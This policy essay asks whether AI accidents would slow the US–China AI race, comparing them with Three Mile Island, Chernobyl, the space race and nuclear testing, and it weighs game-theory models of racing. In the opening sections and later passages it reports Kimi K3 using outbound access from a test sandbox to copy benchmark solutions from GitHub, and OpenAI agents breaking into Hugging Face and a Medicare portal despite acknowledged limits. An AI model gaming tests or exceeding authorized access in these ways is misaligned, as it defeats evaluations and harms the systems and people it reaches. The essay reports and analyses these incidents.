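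Kimi K3 is a large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 for anyone to download. In early August a US firm, Frontier Security, reported that the model had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that Frontier was testing the model's skill at cyber defense with benchmark software from the UK's AI Security Institute. The sandbox blocked incoming traffic but allowed outgoing requests. Kimi K3 discovered this and, without breaking into anything, used ordinary commands to reach GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and copy the test's published solutions.

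Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the model's lack of guardrails "makes this a very good hacking model," as quoted in The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. Looking up the answers is cheating, but it is weak evidence of hacking skill. The story also referred to a sandbox "from" the British institute, which could give readers the impression that a Chinese model had outwitted the British government. Somebody had set up the test incorrectly, and *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over whether to blame the setup or the model.

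News outlets in several countries picked up the story on 7 August. Moon (2026) gave it the headline *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*. The word "also" suggests that, after the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, a Chinese escape looked like another case of the same problem. By the autumn, Catherine Thorbecke's column for Bloomberg Opinion mentioned it in only one sentence, as evidence that the risk is not distinctly American.

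That is a fairly mild reaction to a Chinese model misbehaving during an argument about China. Perhaps people would have paid more attention if there had been a victim. Most of the alarm about Kimi K3 had come earlier, when it scored nearly as well as the best American models. As with DeepSeek, Chinese success seems to have frightened Americans, who were much less interested in the accident.

### How an accident can acquire a foreign author

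After an AI accident, politicians and companies can still direct blame or fear at a foreign rival. They can attribute the attack to a foreign state, allege that a foreign company stole the model, or argue that the rival is the greater danger no matter who caused the harm. If the public believes them, one of the main differences from Sputnik disappears.

An attribution is a claim about who was running the model, and records can often settle it. The strongest evidence would be payment and network records that lead to a known group, along with the instructions in which a person chose the target, all confirmed by a victim or a second government. Records showing that a company's own staff had started the run, with no outside instructions, would refute the attribution. Companies that run models on their own servers tend to keep such records, which allowed Anthropic to accuse GTG-1002 and OpenAI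 to work out that it had attacked Hugging Face.

Nobody has to keep records of who uses a model that anyone can download. Suppose an unknown group used Kimi K3 to attack an American hospital. The model would be Chinese, but the attackers could be from anywhere. A politician might cite the model's origin as proof of China's guilt, though it would be almost no help in identifying the attackers.

A government can also make an accusation before it has the records that would identify the attacker. Hugging Face did not learn whose agents had been in its servers until more than a week after the attack, and Services Australia did not notice its intruder at all. If the agency's analysts had caught the agent in June, they would have seen an unknown attacker inside a national health system and could reasonably have suspected a foreign intelligence service first. OpenAI might have needed weeks to correct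 that guess. A government that had announced retaliation by then would find it hard to back down.

Moonshot already faces accusations of theft over Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused the company of training the model on Nvidia chips that the United States bars from sale to China, and of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has also accused Moonshot and several other Chinese companies of distillation. At the time of Frontier's report, Moonshot had not responded to Kratsios. These accusations were part of an existing trade dispute, so nobody invented them to explain the escape.

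Evidence of distillation would include large numbers of queries to an American model, made before Moonshot finished training Kimi K3, from accounts that investigators can trace to the company. Sales and shipping records could provide evidence about the chips. Moonshot could respond by providing independently audited training records or by showing that the queries were too few to matter.

Even a proven theft would not show that China caused the harm, because stealing a model and directing an attack are separate acts. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, some of its faults may have come from an American model, and that model's developer would have helped shape Kimi K3's behavior.

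Securitization, the appeal to national survival, is the hardest of the three to refute because it doesn't require any claim about who caused the accident. The senators who worried in September that a pause would help China were predicting what China would do if the United States slowed down. They did not suggest that China had anything to do with the Hugging Face attack, so server logs cannot disprove their prediction.

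Evidence can still strengthen or weaken such an argument, though less conclusively. The argument would be stronger if China were building comparable agents and refusing limits that the United States had accepted. It would be weaker if China slowed down too, or if Chinese companies were having the same accidents and could not control their agents either. Another test is whether the proposed remedy would have prevented the harm, and a more powerful American model would not have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare portal.

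So far, nobody seems to have blamed a foreign state for an American company's accident. The accusations against China concern GTG-1002, where Anthropic says the hackers were Chinese, and Kimi K3, where the model was Chinese. But OpenAI admitted responsibility for both of its break-ins, and neither killed anyone. A company whose agents had caused deaths would face ruinous lawsuits and perhaps criminal charges. It would have a strong motive to suggest that foreign hackers had stolen or tampered with its model, and would hold most of the records that could prove otherwise.

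## Three Mile Island and Chernobyl: how states responded to accidents

Two nuclear accidents made governments think seriously about giving up nuclear power, and no AI accident has yet done enough harm to have a similar effect. In March 1979 a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and in April 1986 another exploded at Chernobyl, in what was then Soviet Ukraine. Three Mile Island was an American company's accident on American soil, like the Hugging Face break-in. Chernobyl happened in the United States' main rival. AI has had no comparable accident in a rival country, and the closest case is Kimi K3 looking up the answers to a test.

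Neither accident started a race to build reactors, which suggests that governments respond differently to a failure than to a rival's success. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

### A stuck valve in Pennsylvania

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped working. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it but then stuck open. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the electric power used to open it was off.

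At Three Mile Island, cooling water escaped for more than two hours. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the operators had no instrument that showed whether water covered the reactor's core. They relied on the water level in a connected tank, which looked high, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. The core overheated and partly melted, but the accident would have been minor if they had left the emergency pumps on.

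The Three Mile Island accident released very little radiation. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received 1 millirem on average, about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. About 140,000 people left home anyway, according to a study of warning shots by The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international relations. Officials had contradicted one another, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about an accident and cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days earlier. Some American commentators had doubted the Soviet missile test of August 1957, which they couldn't see, but an invisible danger can evidently cause alarm if people already half believe in it.

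### Stricter rules but no halt

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, which looked well beyond the valve and the operators. It found that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety, and argued that technical fixes would not be enough unless people's attitudes changed. *Commission Recommendations* proposed abolishing the five-member body that ran the NRC and creating a new agency in the executive branch. The *Report of the President's Commission* also called on the industry to set safety standards and arrange independent evaluations, perhaps through the new Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

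After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls the industry's own "policing" group. INPO inspected plants and shared performance figures among all its members, so the operator of a badly run plant would look bad to the others. The NRC tightened the rules on equipment and operator training, and required plants to report significant events immediately to a center that it staffed day and night. It also placed at least two inspectors at every plant. Some of these measures would suit a company that had let its AI agents keep running after a security alert.

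In *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island Remarks Announcing Actions*, Carter (1979) accepted nearly all of the commission's recommendations, but he kept the five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and proposed giving it a stronger chairman. He endorsed the NRC's pause in licensing if it lasted no more than six months. "We do not have the luxury of abandoning nuclear power," he said. He cited recent events in Iran and the danger of relying on foreign oil, and said that one nuclear plant could replace 35,000 barrels of oil a day.

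Even though no foreign country caused the Three Mile Island accident, President Carter justified continuing with nuclear power by pointing to a threat from abroad, much as senators pointed to China in September 2026. But he did not use the accident as a reason to build faster. He also called nuclear power an energy source of last resort, which Eisenhower probably would not have said about missiles.

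### How much of the decline the accident explains

The figures below, added up from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, don't support the common belief that Three Mile Island ended the construction of nuclear plants in the United States.

| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Operable reactors at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1974 | 129 | 16 | 55 |
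| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 70 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 | 78 |
| 1983–1986 | 0 | 16 | 101 |

US reactor orders fell from 42 in 1973 to four in 1975 and two in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. Utilities eventually cancelled 124 orders, 53 of them by the end of 1978. They kept finishing plants after the accident, and the number of operable reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to a peak of 112 in 1990.

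The collapse had mostly economic causes, as *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) explains. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 cut this to around 3%. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20% more capacity than they need at peak demand, and from 1975 they had at least 30% more. Interest rates reached about 20% between 1979 and 1981, which was ruinous for projects that took years to finish. Some builders had also started work with as little as a tenth of the design complete.

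Koomey and Hultman conclude that these and similar factors together did more than the accident to prevent new orders. They accept that the stricter rules raised costs and delayed some plants already under construction, and that the accident damaged the industry's credibility. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, give a similar warning about the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, because the industry was already in economic trouble in much of the world.

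Reactor cancellations rose after Three Mile Island, from 37 in the four years before 1979 to 48 in the next four. Interest rates peaked in the same period, so the accident may not have caused even the 11 extra cancellations, but it may have caused more than 11 if cancellations would otherwise have fallen. The accident probably explains a modest part of the industry's decline. Its largest effect may have come later, when interest rates fell and the industry still didn't recover. Regulators approved no new reactors until 2012.

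A comparable AI accident would probably do less damage to the AI industry than Three Mile Island did to nuclear power. Reactor orders had peaked in 1973, so the nuclear industry was already struggling when the accident happened in 1979. The AI industry in 2026 is much closer to nuclear power in 1973, with investment in data centers and chips rising steeply.

### A rival's accident

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government at first tried to conceal it. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormally high radiation. Moscow admitted the accident only after Swedish pressure, and still claimed to have the situation under control. By then fallout was spreading across Europe. According to The Option Space, the Soviet authorities initially evacuated about 116,000 people and resettled another 210,000 after 1990. By contrast, Moscow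 had announced Sputnik about three hours after its launch in 1957.

After Chernobyl, Western countries needed earlier warning of accidents and safer Soviet reactors. Their governments did not treat the accident as a chance to pull ahead by building more reactors, probably because it revealed no Soviet lead to catch up with and because more reactors in France or the United States would not have kept Soviet fallout out of Sweden. The Soviet Union had 14 other reactors of the Chernobyl type, and in August 1986 it told foreign experts about the changes it was making to them, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

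Governments that wanted nuclear power also had a common interest in rescuing it. At an international meeting in September, one delegate said that Chernobyl had dealt it "a near-fatal blow" and that the industry's future was at stake, according to the IAEA record. Hungary's delegate expected the number of nuclear plants to grow and wanted them to be safe. A second Soviet explosion could have turned voters against reactors everywhere, so governments had reason to want the Soviet Union to run its reactors well. In 1957, by contrast, Americans feared a more competent Soviet rocket program.

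The United States is a poor test because its utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978, so it probably would not have started a reactor race in 1986 whatever happened in the Soviet Union. Sweden and West Germany, which were in the path of the fallout, are more relevant, and they wanted information.

### Two conventions in five months

The September meeting took place at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-affiliated body in Vienna. The agency belonged to neither side in the Cold War, and the Soviet Union was already a member. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that the agency's board decided on 21 May, less than four weeks after the explosion, to have two agreements drafted. Experts from 62 member states and ten international organizations wrote them there between 21 July and 15 August.

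Later in August, Soviet specialists explained the accident to some 500 experts at another meeting in Vienna. Gittus (1986), in *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident*, reports that the agency's director general, Hans Blix, opened the meeting by drawing parallels with the response to Three Mile Island. But after Three Mile Island, the agency had only reviewed its voluntary safety standards and, from 1982, offered expert inspections to countries that asked for them. The 1979 accident had done no significant harm in other countries, and the United States could correct its own rules without a treaty.

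The conventions opened for signature on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion. The first, on early notification, came into force on 27 October and now has 136 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. This convention requires a country to tell its neighbors and the IAEA about a nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border, including when and where it happened. The second provides for countries to help one another after an accident.

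The experts could finish in under four weeks because much of the work was already done. An earlier group had recommended such cooperation in June 1982, which led to the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). The Soviet Union had helped to draft these voluntary guidelines, and Chernobyl prompted states to use them as the basis of the binding notification convention.

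The obligation was fairly light, however. Neither convention required anyone to close a reactor or build fewer, and the Soviet Union was preparing to run other reactors at Chernobyl itself, with crews commuting from Kiev because the area was too contaminated to live in. It is also unclear whether the notification rule would have helped in April, and the Los Angeles Times quotes no clear Soviet answer. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, blamed the delay on a failure to understand how large the accident was and that contamination would cross the border. If he was telling the truth, a duty to report would not have achieved much by itself.

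### Five conditions for an agreement

The Option Space examines why only some warning shots lead to international agreements. Its main cases are the two nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and COVID-19. It chose them because they are well documented and distinct, come up often in discussions of AI governance, and led to different amounts of cooperation. It concludes that an agreement is more likely when five conditions already hold: a capable institution, clear attribution, harm in several countries, political alignment and available solutions.

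The variety of outcomes is useful because a study of successes alone couldn't show what was missing elsewhere. But The Option Space derived its five conditions from four main cases and did not test them on new ones, so a different list might have fitted equally well. Frequently cited cases may also be unusually dramatic. Fukushima, which The Option Space mentions only briefly, is a reason not to rely too heavily on the list. It received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA was still in place, but it led only to a non-binding plan. The Option Space presents the conditions as a rough guide rather than a way to predict events.

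AI compares worst with nuclear power on institutions. No international body has both the technical expertise to investigate an AI incident and the standing to bring hostile governments together to write a treaty. The Option Space argues that even the simple agreements of 1986 would have taken years without the IAEA. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 lets the two governments exchange messages, but it cannot replace an agency with its own experts and lawyers.

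Investigators could easily trace the fallout from Chernobyl to a Soviet reactor. With COVID-19, governments argued over whether the virus had come from nature or a laboratory, which made cooperation harder. The Option Space expects AI incidents to be hard to attribute too, because the cause could be the model, the way a company deployed it or someone's misuse. Events in 2026 suggest that it can be easier to identify the system responsible than to explain its behavior. OpenAI established from its own records that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it and METR still gave different accounts of why. Knowing which system was responsible is enough for a treaty on notification, but a treaty on how to build safe agents would also require knowing why the system acted as it did.

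Harm in several countries is probably the easiest condition for AI to meet, because an agent can reach a foreign server as easily as a domestic one. The harm must also be serious, and a breach as minor as the one at Medicare will not produce a treaty. The Option Space describes a scenario in which a rogue AI system shuts down electricity grids in several countries for a week, which would easily meet this condition, though perhaps not the others.

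How easily rival governments can agree depends on the measure. The Cold War did not prevent the 1986 conventions, which weakened neither side's position against the other, and Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness, glasnost, made it easier for Moscow to sign. A promise to report AI accidents would likewise weaken neither Washington nor Beijing, but a limit on the development of frontier models would be harder to agree on because each suspects that slowing down would help the other. The chemical company DuPont helped negotiators on the ozone layer by supporting regulation once it had profitable alternatives to the harmful chemicals, whereas the AI executives who asked for a slower pace in September have no comparable alternative to sell.

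With AI, governments also have more to work with on reporting than on prevention. American bills already define an incident and set deadlines for reporting one, and diplomats could adapt these provisions much as they adapted the IAEA's guidelines. But nobody has a proven way to keep a capable agent within its instructions, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. After a serious incident, governments might therefore agree fairly quickly to warn one another without agreeing on how to prevent the next one.

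### Where reactors and AI differ

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI governance and lists common objections to the comparison. AI has many uses, private companies develop much of it, it is hard to detect, and experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. Much of that literature concerns nuclear weapons, but three differences matter more when comparing AI with the two reactor accidents.

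The most important difference from AI is that being first to build reactors brought no great advantage. Countries competed to export them, but a utility that finished its reactor a year late could still use it, and no government expected an early lead in nuclear power to become permanent. Many people in AI do expect something close to a permanent lead. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines an arms race with a patent race, where the first to succeed gains a lasting advantage. In the model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can even increase the risk by encouraging them to deploy immature systems sooner.

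This difference seriously limits what we can learn about AI from Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Carter could accept a six-month pause in licensing without worrying that the Soviet Union would use the time to gain a lasting advantage in nuclear power. An American president who paused AI after an accident would worry that China might gain such an advantage, even if the accident had frightened the Chinese too. The advantage may turn out to be imaginary, but governments that believe in it will still worry about a rival gaining it.

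Instruments could also detect the harm from reactors. Radiation monitors at Sweden's Forsmark plant exposed the Soviet cover-up of Chernobyl in two days, and measurements helped American investigators establish that the release from Three Mile Island was tiny. AI has no equivalent instruments, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it. A notification treaty for AI would therefore be harder to enforce, and would probably need inspectors with access to companies' records. This difference matters less to whether an accident would start a race, since governments can't respond to an accident that nobody has detected.

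Military nuclear programs, including weapons testing, continued after both accidents, and governments could regulate power stations more strictly without giving up any warheads. The notification convention makes reporting mandatory for the facilities and activities it lists and voluntary for other accidents, according to *Übereinkommen über die frühzeitige Benachrichtigung bei nuklearen Unfällen*, a summary from Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt. At the September meeting, Belgium asked the countries with nuclear weapons for a separate statement of their intentions, and all five made one, according to the IAEA record.

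Governments would find it harder to slow civilian AI while leaving military AI alone than they did with nuclear technology. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using general skills in programming and finding software flaws, which both software companies and intelligence agencies would pay for. A government could exempt its armed forces from any limit, but a company that trained a frontier model for the military would have built most of what it needed for a commercial one.

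## When accidents slow a race and when they do not

The United States and China are already in an AI race, so an accident would not have to start one. The closest comparisons for judging whether an accident would slow that race are the space race and the nuclear arms race, which both continued despite serious accidents. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl are little help, because being first to build reactors brought no great advantage.

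Those accidents did not all have the same effect, partly because they were different kinds of failure. Sometimes a machine fails to perform as its makers designed it to, and the natural response is to do more work on the technology. If the makers instead lose control of a machine, so that it works but does harm they never intended, people are more likely to ask whether anyone should be using the technology at all.

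### The Vanguard explosion

The Vanguard rocket that exploded on 6 December 1957 was a plain failure to perform. NASA's *From Sputnik I to TV-3* explains that the crew at Cape Canaveral considered the launch a test, the first of a complete Vanguard. The day before, a vice president of the Martin Company, which built the rocket, said publicly that it would not reach orbit, because three failures in every seven tries were normal. But newspapers had presented the launch as the American answer to Sputnik, and thousands of people came to watch. The rocket rose about four feet, lost thrust, fell back and blew up. Its small satellite landed clear of the fire and kept transmitting from the ground.

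Lyndon Johnson called the situation "most humiliating." Soviet delegates at the United Nations asked the Americans if they wanted help under a Soviet program for backward nations. Time's *The Death of TV-3* listed the satellite's new nicknames, including flopnik, kaputnik and sputternik. So many people tried to sell Martin shares that the New York Stock Exchange suspended trading in them for an hour and a half.

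People took the Vanguard explosion as proof that the country was behind, so they wanted another rocket. The field manager's first orders were to clean up and get the next rocket ready. The crew worked around the clock to repair the launch stand, but the replacement broke up in February after 57 seconds of normal flight, according to NASA's *Success-and After*. When the Army's second Explorer satellite fell into the Atlantic on 5 March, the Defense Department within hours ordered a third attempt. By then the public had moved its hopes from Vanguard to the Army team. Astronomy's *Dec. 6, 1957* adds that the explosion gave momentum to the idea of a single space agency, so the accident may have helped create NASA.

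The race also cut the investigation short. Martin blamed low pressure in the fuel tank, while General Electric, which made the engine, blamed a loose fuel line and suggested that Martin's workers had been using the lines as ladders. Vanguard's technical director privately conceded that the cause seemed "indeterminate," but he accepted Martin's explanation because the project had no time for a long dispute. General Electric raised the minimum tank pressure by 30%, and the engine started without trouble in its next 14 firings. The rushed fix worked, but a company that fixed an AI agent based on a similar guess might not find out so quickly if the guess was wrong.

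### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

On 27 January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. On 24 April the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute of his Soyuz 1 spacecraft failed. Each country stopped launching crews while it fixed its spacecraft, and both resumed in October 1968. Americans landed on the moon the following July.

The deaths therefore slowed both programs for about a year and a half without ending the race. Neither country gave up much by pausing, because neither could win a race to the moon without a spacecraft that kept its crew alive. One country's accident also didn't restrain the other. The Soviet Union launched Komarov less than three months after the Apollo fire, although Soviet engineers could learn little about their own parachute from a fire in an American cabin.

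AI companies may find it harder than NASA did to know when a pause should end. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how NASA worked out what had probably gone wrong in Apollo 1. The door had worn the insulation off a wire near a leaky coolant line. The cabin was full of pure oxygen and flammable material. The crew had to vent the cabin before they could open the hatch, but the controls for venting it were behind the fire. NASA then built a new spacecraft that worked on 15 of its next 16 missions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies can't do anything similar because they don't understand their models well enough. When a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behavior becomes rare.

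This slightly understates what investigators can learn. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and METR identified impossible test questions, exposed passwords and several missed alarms, all of which a company can fix. But nobody found a specific fault inside the model, comparable to the worn wire, that made agents ignore limits they had acknowledged in writing. Without such a fault to fix, a company has no clear way to tell when the repair is finished. It might pause for longer than NASA did, or resume when it runs out of patience.

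### Castle Bravo

Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, was a failure of control, but the bomb worked better as a weapon than anyone had expected. It exploded with about two and a half times the force its designers had predicted. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew later died.

The fallout strengthened an international campaign against nuclear testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended their tests in late 1958, in the middle of the arms race and without a treaty. The suspension lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. On 30 October it set off the most powerful nuclear explosion ever, according to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay about arms races based on mistakes. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that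 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Meanwhile, the American stockpile grew from fewer than 2,000 warheads in 1954 to more than 25,000 in 1963.

Castle Bravo was only one cause of the treaty, which also followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Still, the treaty is the best example of an accident producing restraint between rivals during a race. It restricted the kind of testing that spread the fallout but did not limit the weapons themselves, much as the conventions after Chernobyl did not limit reactors. Governments could respond to an AI accident similarly, for example by forbidding companies to test hacking agents on computers with any route to the internet. That might well prevent another Hugging Face break-in, but companies could go on building more powerful models as fast as before.

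The break-in was a failure of control too, since the agents were skilled but acted without authorization. But AI companies have a commercial reason to treat control as another kind of performance. Customers want agents that stay within their instructions, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't do so reliably. If a Chinese company then released an equally capable agent that reliably stayed within its instructions, Americans might see the accident as they saw Vanguard, as evidence that they were falling behind. A race to control agents would be better than most races, but it would also give companies a reason to keep building them.

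### Why a greater danger might not slow anyone down

Game theory provides a more general argument that accidents won't slow a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players, such as the United States and China, who are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any human mental task. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. In the model:

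- V is the value of a safe AGI
- I is the cost of deploying it
- π is the probability that it turns out to be safe
- D is the cost of a catastrophe to each player
- S is the share of the value that goes to the follower

The two players can then expect:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A catastrophe would hurt the follower as much as the leader, so a player gains no protection by letting the other go first. The term (1 − π)D therefore appears in both lines and cancels when a player compares leading with following. The rule is then to deploy once V exceeds I / [(1 − 2S)π], however large D is.

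Deploying makes sense on its own merits only if the leader's payoff is above zero. This requires V to exceed [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π], a threshold that does rise with D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region," where players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, π is 0.9 and the follower gains nothing. A player will deploy rather than follow if V is above about 11, whatever D is. For deploying to have a positive expected payoff, V must be above about 22 if D is 100, and above about 122 if D is 1,000. In the second case a V of 100 is too low, and the leader expects to lose 20. But the follower expects to lose 100, so both players would still rather lead.

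So far, a greater danger has no effect on the race. It speeds the race up if a player believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Tan's equation 7 gives the new threshold for deploying, assuming that the winner takes everything:

[I − D(π_self − π_rival)] / π_self

Here D does matter, but a larger D encourages deployment instead of deterring it. If a player puts its own chance of safety at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.8, the threshold falls from about 11 when D is 0 to 0 when D is 100. At that point the player would deploy a worthless system to keep the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium." Both rivals can easily believe they are the safer one, though at most one can be right. Tan cites the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have all justified competing on roughly these grounds.

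Tan treats a warning shot as news that D is larger than people thought. This news doesn't change how fast evenly matched players race, but it speeds up players who trust themselves more than each other. Tan writes in the abstract that warning shots will fail to deter the race, but he allows in the paper that one could work if it frightened governments into changing the payoffs. Governments could require a large deposit from the leader before it deploys, and keep the money if the leader deploys without an independent safety certificate. They could also require the winner to share the prize.

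Both remedies are difficult. Removing the suicide region completely would require a deposit of twice D, which Tan concedes nobody could pay if D were the cost of global ruin. A smaller deposit would still help. Splitting the prize equally would remove any reason to rush, but the fear of losing that drives the race would also make rivals reluctant to promise a split.

The algebra is sound, but the assumptions may not fit. As evidence, Tan points out that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, while experts were warning of catastrophe. This is weak support, because the race would also have sped up if governments had not believed the experts. The model also assumes that the follower gets almost nothing. Governments may believe this, but companies that trail the leaders in AI still earn money. Besides raising D, an accident can also change what people believe about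 their own chances of deploying AI safely.

### A worked example

A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, illustrates why it matters whose safety people start to doubt. Suppose that winning the race is worth *V* to a country and that a catastrophe harms everyone by an amount *D*. The chance of a catastrophe is *a* if the country deploys first and *r* if its rival does. Racing gives the country an even chance of deploying first, while slowing down means its rival will.

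If the country races, it can expect ½[(1 − a)V − aD] from the half of cases in which it wins, and −½rD from the half in which it loses. If it slows down, it can expect −rD. Racing is therefore better by:

½[(1 − a)V + (r − a)D]

Apart from the cost of deploying and the even odds, this is the comparison behind Tan's equation 7. The table sets V at 100.

| Situation | a | r | D | Racing | Slowing | Advantage of racing |
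|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A moderate danger | 0.1 | 0.2 | 100 | 30 | −20 | 50 |
| People learn that a catastrophe would be far worse | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1,000 | −105 | −200 | 95 |
| An accident makes the country doubt its own AI | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1,000 | −215 | −200 | −15 |
| The accident makes it doubt its rival's AI as well | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1,000 | −315 | −400 | 85 |

Raising D from 100 to 1,000 makes both racing and slowing down much worse, but it nearly doubles the advantage of racing because the country trusts itself more than its rival. If a domestic accident raises a to 0.3 with D still at 1,000, the country does better by slowing down, but only if it considers its own AI at least seven percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe than its rival's.

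In the last row, the accident has convinced people that nobody can control this technology, and racing is again far better. That is a problem for anyone who hopes an accident will teach a general lesson about AI. If Americans had decided in July 2026 that OpenAI was unusually careless, they would have had a reason to restrain it even if China carried on. But if they decided all such agents were dangerous, they might reasonably fear the Chinese ones too. News that Kimi K3 had "also" escaped its testing environment points toward the general lesson.

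An accident can also raise V, as the break-in may have done by showing how skilled the agents were. If V doubles to 200 in the third row, the advantage of racing rises from −15 to 20.

The example treats a country as a single decision-maker that cautiously weighs costs and benefits, although politicians answer to voters and companies to investors. It also leaves out what a country might learn by waiting. Its most doubtful assumption is that the rival would take the lead whenever the country slowed down.

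### The missile gap

Americans badly misjudged what the Soviet Union would do while they were reacting to Sputnik. On 7 November 1957, a secret study for President Eisenhower, the Gaither Report, warned of a "missile gap," meaning a Soviet lead in missiles that could reach the United States. NASA's *60 years ago* describes Johnson's Senate hearings that month as being about this perceived gap. By the summer of 1958, the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred such missiles, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1961. That could have been enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground.

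In June 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, while the United States had about 40. *Are you really in a race?* takes this account from Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation and had himself believed that the Soviet Union was ahead. The Soviet Union had decided in 1958 against a rapid buildup, but its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged that belief by claiming to turn out missiles "like sausages."

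The essay argues that the American rush brought forward the stockpiling of these missiles by about five years. That figure is a guess, since both countries had been developing missiles before Sputnik. But the Soviet Union did build up its forces a few years later, so the United States may have helped create the race it thought it was already losing. Eisenhower had better information from spy-plane photographs, but it didn't prevent this because he kept the photographs secret.

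The essay mainly collects false alarms, so we can't conclude from it that rivals usually aren't racing. It also mentions errors in the other direction, such as the American belief that the Soviet Union would need ten years to build an atomic bomb, when it took four. Chinese AI companies have good models, but nobody knows whether they would keep going at full speed if the Americans slowed down. Senators were arguing about that in September, with much less evidence than they had on how good the Chinese models were.

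### What a joint slowdown would change

The result of the worked example changes if the rival might slow down too. Suppose the two countries could slow down together, each still had an even chance of winning, and the extra care cut the chance of a catastrophe to 0.05. With D at 1,000, each country could then expect −2.5, compared with −105 from racing.

A country that slows down first has to guess whether its rival will follow. With D at 100 and the original risks, slowing is the better bet only if the rival is more than 80% likely to follow. With D at 1,000, that threshold falls to 48%. After the accident that makes people doubt everyone's AI, it falls to 21%, or 35% if the joint slowdown cuts the risk only to 0.2. So the fear that makes racing attractive when the rival is certain to continue also justifies slowing at lower odds that the rival will follow.

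Tan discusses a related result from a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that they describe players choosing before the race begins, whereas in his model the rival is already racing. The distinction is fair, but countries can reconsider during a race, as the nuclear powers did when they temporarily stopped testing in 1958.

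In the example, each side would still be tempted to cheat when D is 100. A country that secretly raced while its rival slowed down could expect 80, compared with 42.5 for keeping its word. When D is 1,000, cheating is the worse choice, with an expected result of −10 compared with −2.5. But an overconfident country that put the risk from its own AI at 0.04 would expect 56 from cheating even then, and would probably go ahead.

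Promises therefore aren't enough without some way to check them. President Nixon publicly gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the United States really did stop and destroy its stocks. But according to *Are you really in a race?*, the Soviet Union assumed the Americans were cheating and, at least partly for that reason, went on to run the largest biological weapons program in history.

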